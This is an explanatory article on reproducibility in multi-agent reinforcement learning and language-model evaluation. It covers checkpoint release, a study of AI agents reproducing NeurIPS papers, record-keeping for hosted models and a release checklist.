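A released checkpoint lets other researchers test their followers with the same leader and apply measures that the original paper didn't use. For example, with checkpoints of *ColorGrid*'s jointly trained pairs, they could replay the game, count each agent's blocks and measure recovery time.

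A third use is to continue training, perhaps with a new reward. The parameters alone may not be enough for this, because the training program also uses its position in any schedule, such as a rising penalty, and running averages that control the size of its updates. Hawili and colleagues saved this full state, which allowed them to extend promising runs from 40 million steps to 250 million.

One checkpoint can't show how much training runs vary, no matter how many games it plays. Hawili and colleagues rate their agents on chess's Elo scale, and their 95% intervals account only for variation between games played by the same checkpoints. If they retrained the winning method with another seed, its rating could fall outside the interval. Releasing a checkpoint from every run, including failed ones, solves most of this problem.

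*ColorGrid* describes its public GitHub repository as containing environment code, model checkpoints and visualizations of the agents' paths. The paper doesn't identify the training runs that produced the checkpoints, and its list of the repository's contents doesn't include scores for individual runs. Anyone using a checkpoint should first find out whether it is a leader or a follower, whether it could see the goal, and which rewards it was trained with.

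The code is essential because the paper's description isn't enough to rebuild the network. It lists two convolutional layers, which scan the board for local patterns. On a 32 × 32 board, two such layers would pass on

$$28 \times 28 \times 64 = 50{,}176$$

numbers, but the next layer expects 43,264. That is $26 \times 26 \times 64$, the output of three layers. A network built from the description would not fit together, and a checkpoint would not load into it.

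A checkpoint that loads can still give misleading results. If the original game lists red blocks before blue and a rebuilt version reverses them, the leader will head for the wrong colour without any error message. A recurrent follower's behaviour also depends on when the program clears its memory. Notes with the checkpoint should record the block order and when memory is cleared, as well as the seed, the training step, the partner and the rule used to select the checkpoint.

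### What other benchmarks release

Hawili and colleagues graded 16 multi-agent benchmarks and games on 22 features, using official releases as they stood in September 2026. *ColorGrid* wasn't among them. Fourteen of the 16 included code for training baseline agents, but only six offered official trained agents that anyone could still download: Gigastep, MAgent2, SMACv2, Honor of Kings Arena, Overcooked-AI and Melting Pot 2.0.

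Dead links and third-party copies didn't count. None of the 16 came with separate maps for training, choosing and testing, or with a tool that rates agents with confidence intervals.

The grading is unusually easy to check, because a public file gives a source for each of the 352 grades, almost always with a quotation. The choice of features favours Hawili and colleagues' own benchmark, which gets full marks on all 22. Two of those marks, including the one for trained agents, are for a promised release of code and checkpoints, which will become public only when a journal or conference accepts the paper.

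### What happens when agents try to reproduce a paper

Good materials should let a stranger reproduce the result. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RECLAIM* with AI agents and 100 machine-learning papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, they fixed one result to reproduce, a tolerance and a limit on computing time. Four agents each tried every paper once. A separate language model graded the attempts from logs and saved outputs rather than from the agents' own reports.

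| What the paper's authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

This evidence supports releasing code more clearly than releasing weights. For the strongest agent overall, the gap between the top and bottom tiers was larger than chance would explain, but the gap between the top two tiers could have been due to chance. The tiers also contain different papers, and papers with more complete releases may be easier to reproduce for other reasons.

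The agents were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the percentages don't show what the strongest agents could do. Failed attempts used 29% of their budgets on average, so lack of computing time wasn't the obstacle.

In 38 of the 400 attempts, the agent measured the wrong released item, such as a different model from the one in the paper. For seven papers, the released model's description or settings file contradicted the paper. In another 24 attempts, the agent failed to install the software, in some cases because a package had no ready-made version for the cluster's processors. Releases with clear labels and a complete record of the software would prevent many of these failures.

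In 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent made a subtle mistake or the result varies with the seed and the hardware. If the original papers had published scores from ten seeds, a reader could see whether the new result was unusual.

### What to save for hosted language models

Evaluators can't release a checkpoint of a hosted model, because the company keeps the weights and may change or retire the model. They can record what they sent and what came back:

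- the exact model version, the provider and the date of every run;
- all settings, such as the temperature, the reasoning effort and the limit on reply length;
- the full prompts, including system instructions and descriptions of tools;
- complete transcripts, with tool calls, tool results, errors and retries;
- the code, prompts and model behind the simulated user;
- the grader's instructions and each of its verdicts.

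Salunkhe and colleagues point out that running an agent again won't produce the same transcript, but that saved runs let others repeat the grading. Transcripts from a tracking test should include the user's hidden preference at every turn and the moment it changed. Other researchers could then count how many times an assistant wrongly abandoned an unchanged goal, even if the original paper didn't report this number.

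Testing a new assistant requires the simulated user itself, because the assistant would ask different questions from those in old transcripts and get different answers. Zhang and colleagues say they release the code for their simulated user, along with the scoring program, the baseline agents and the settings. Fixed rules decide what their user reveals and a language model words the replies, so replacing that model should affect the test less than if it decided everything. An open-weight model is the safest choice for this role, since others can keep a copy.

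When a hosted model changes, an evaluator should rerun at least one older assistant alongside the new one to check that the test hasn't changed. The evaluator may also want to keep some conversations private or generate new ones for each round, because future models may train on anything public.

Private data can prevent a full release, as with the commercial sessions that Zhang and colleagues analysed. In such cases, releasing the judges' instructions and a few invented examples would at least show how the judges decided.

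### Release checklist

1. The exact code for the environment, training and scoring, with software versions and hardware.
2. A settings file for every published result, covering the rewards, the rate of goal changes and who could see the goal.
3. The seed and score of every run, including those that collapsed.
4. A checkpoint from every training run, for leaders as well as followers, labelled with its role, training step, partner and selection rule. The full training state should be there too if others may want to continue.
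5. Logs or transcripts that record the true goal at each step or turn.
6. For hosted models, the version, dates, settings and prompts.
7. The simulated user and the grader, with their code, prompts and verdicts.
8. One command that recalculates a published number from the saved logs, and another that runs a short new test.
9. A licence and a permanent archive, so that the links still work in five years.
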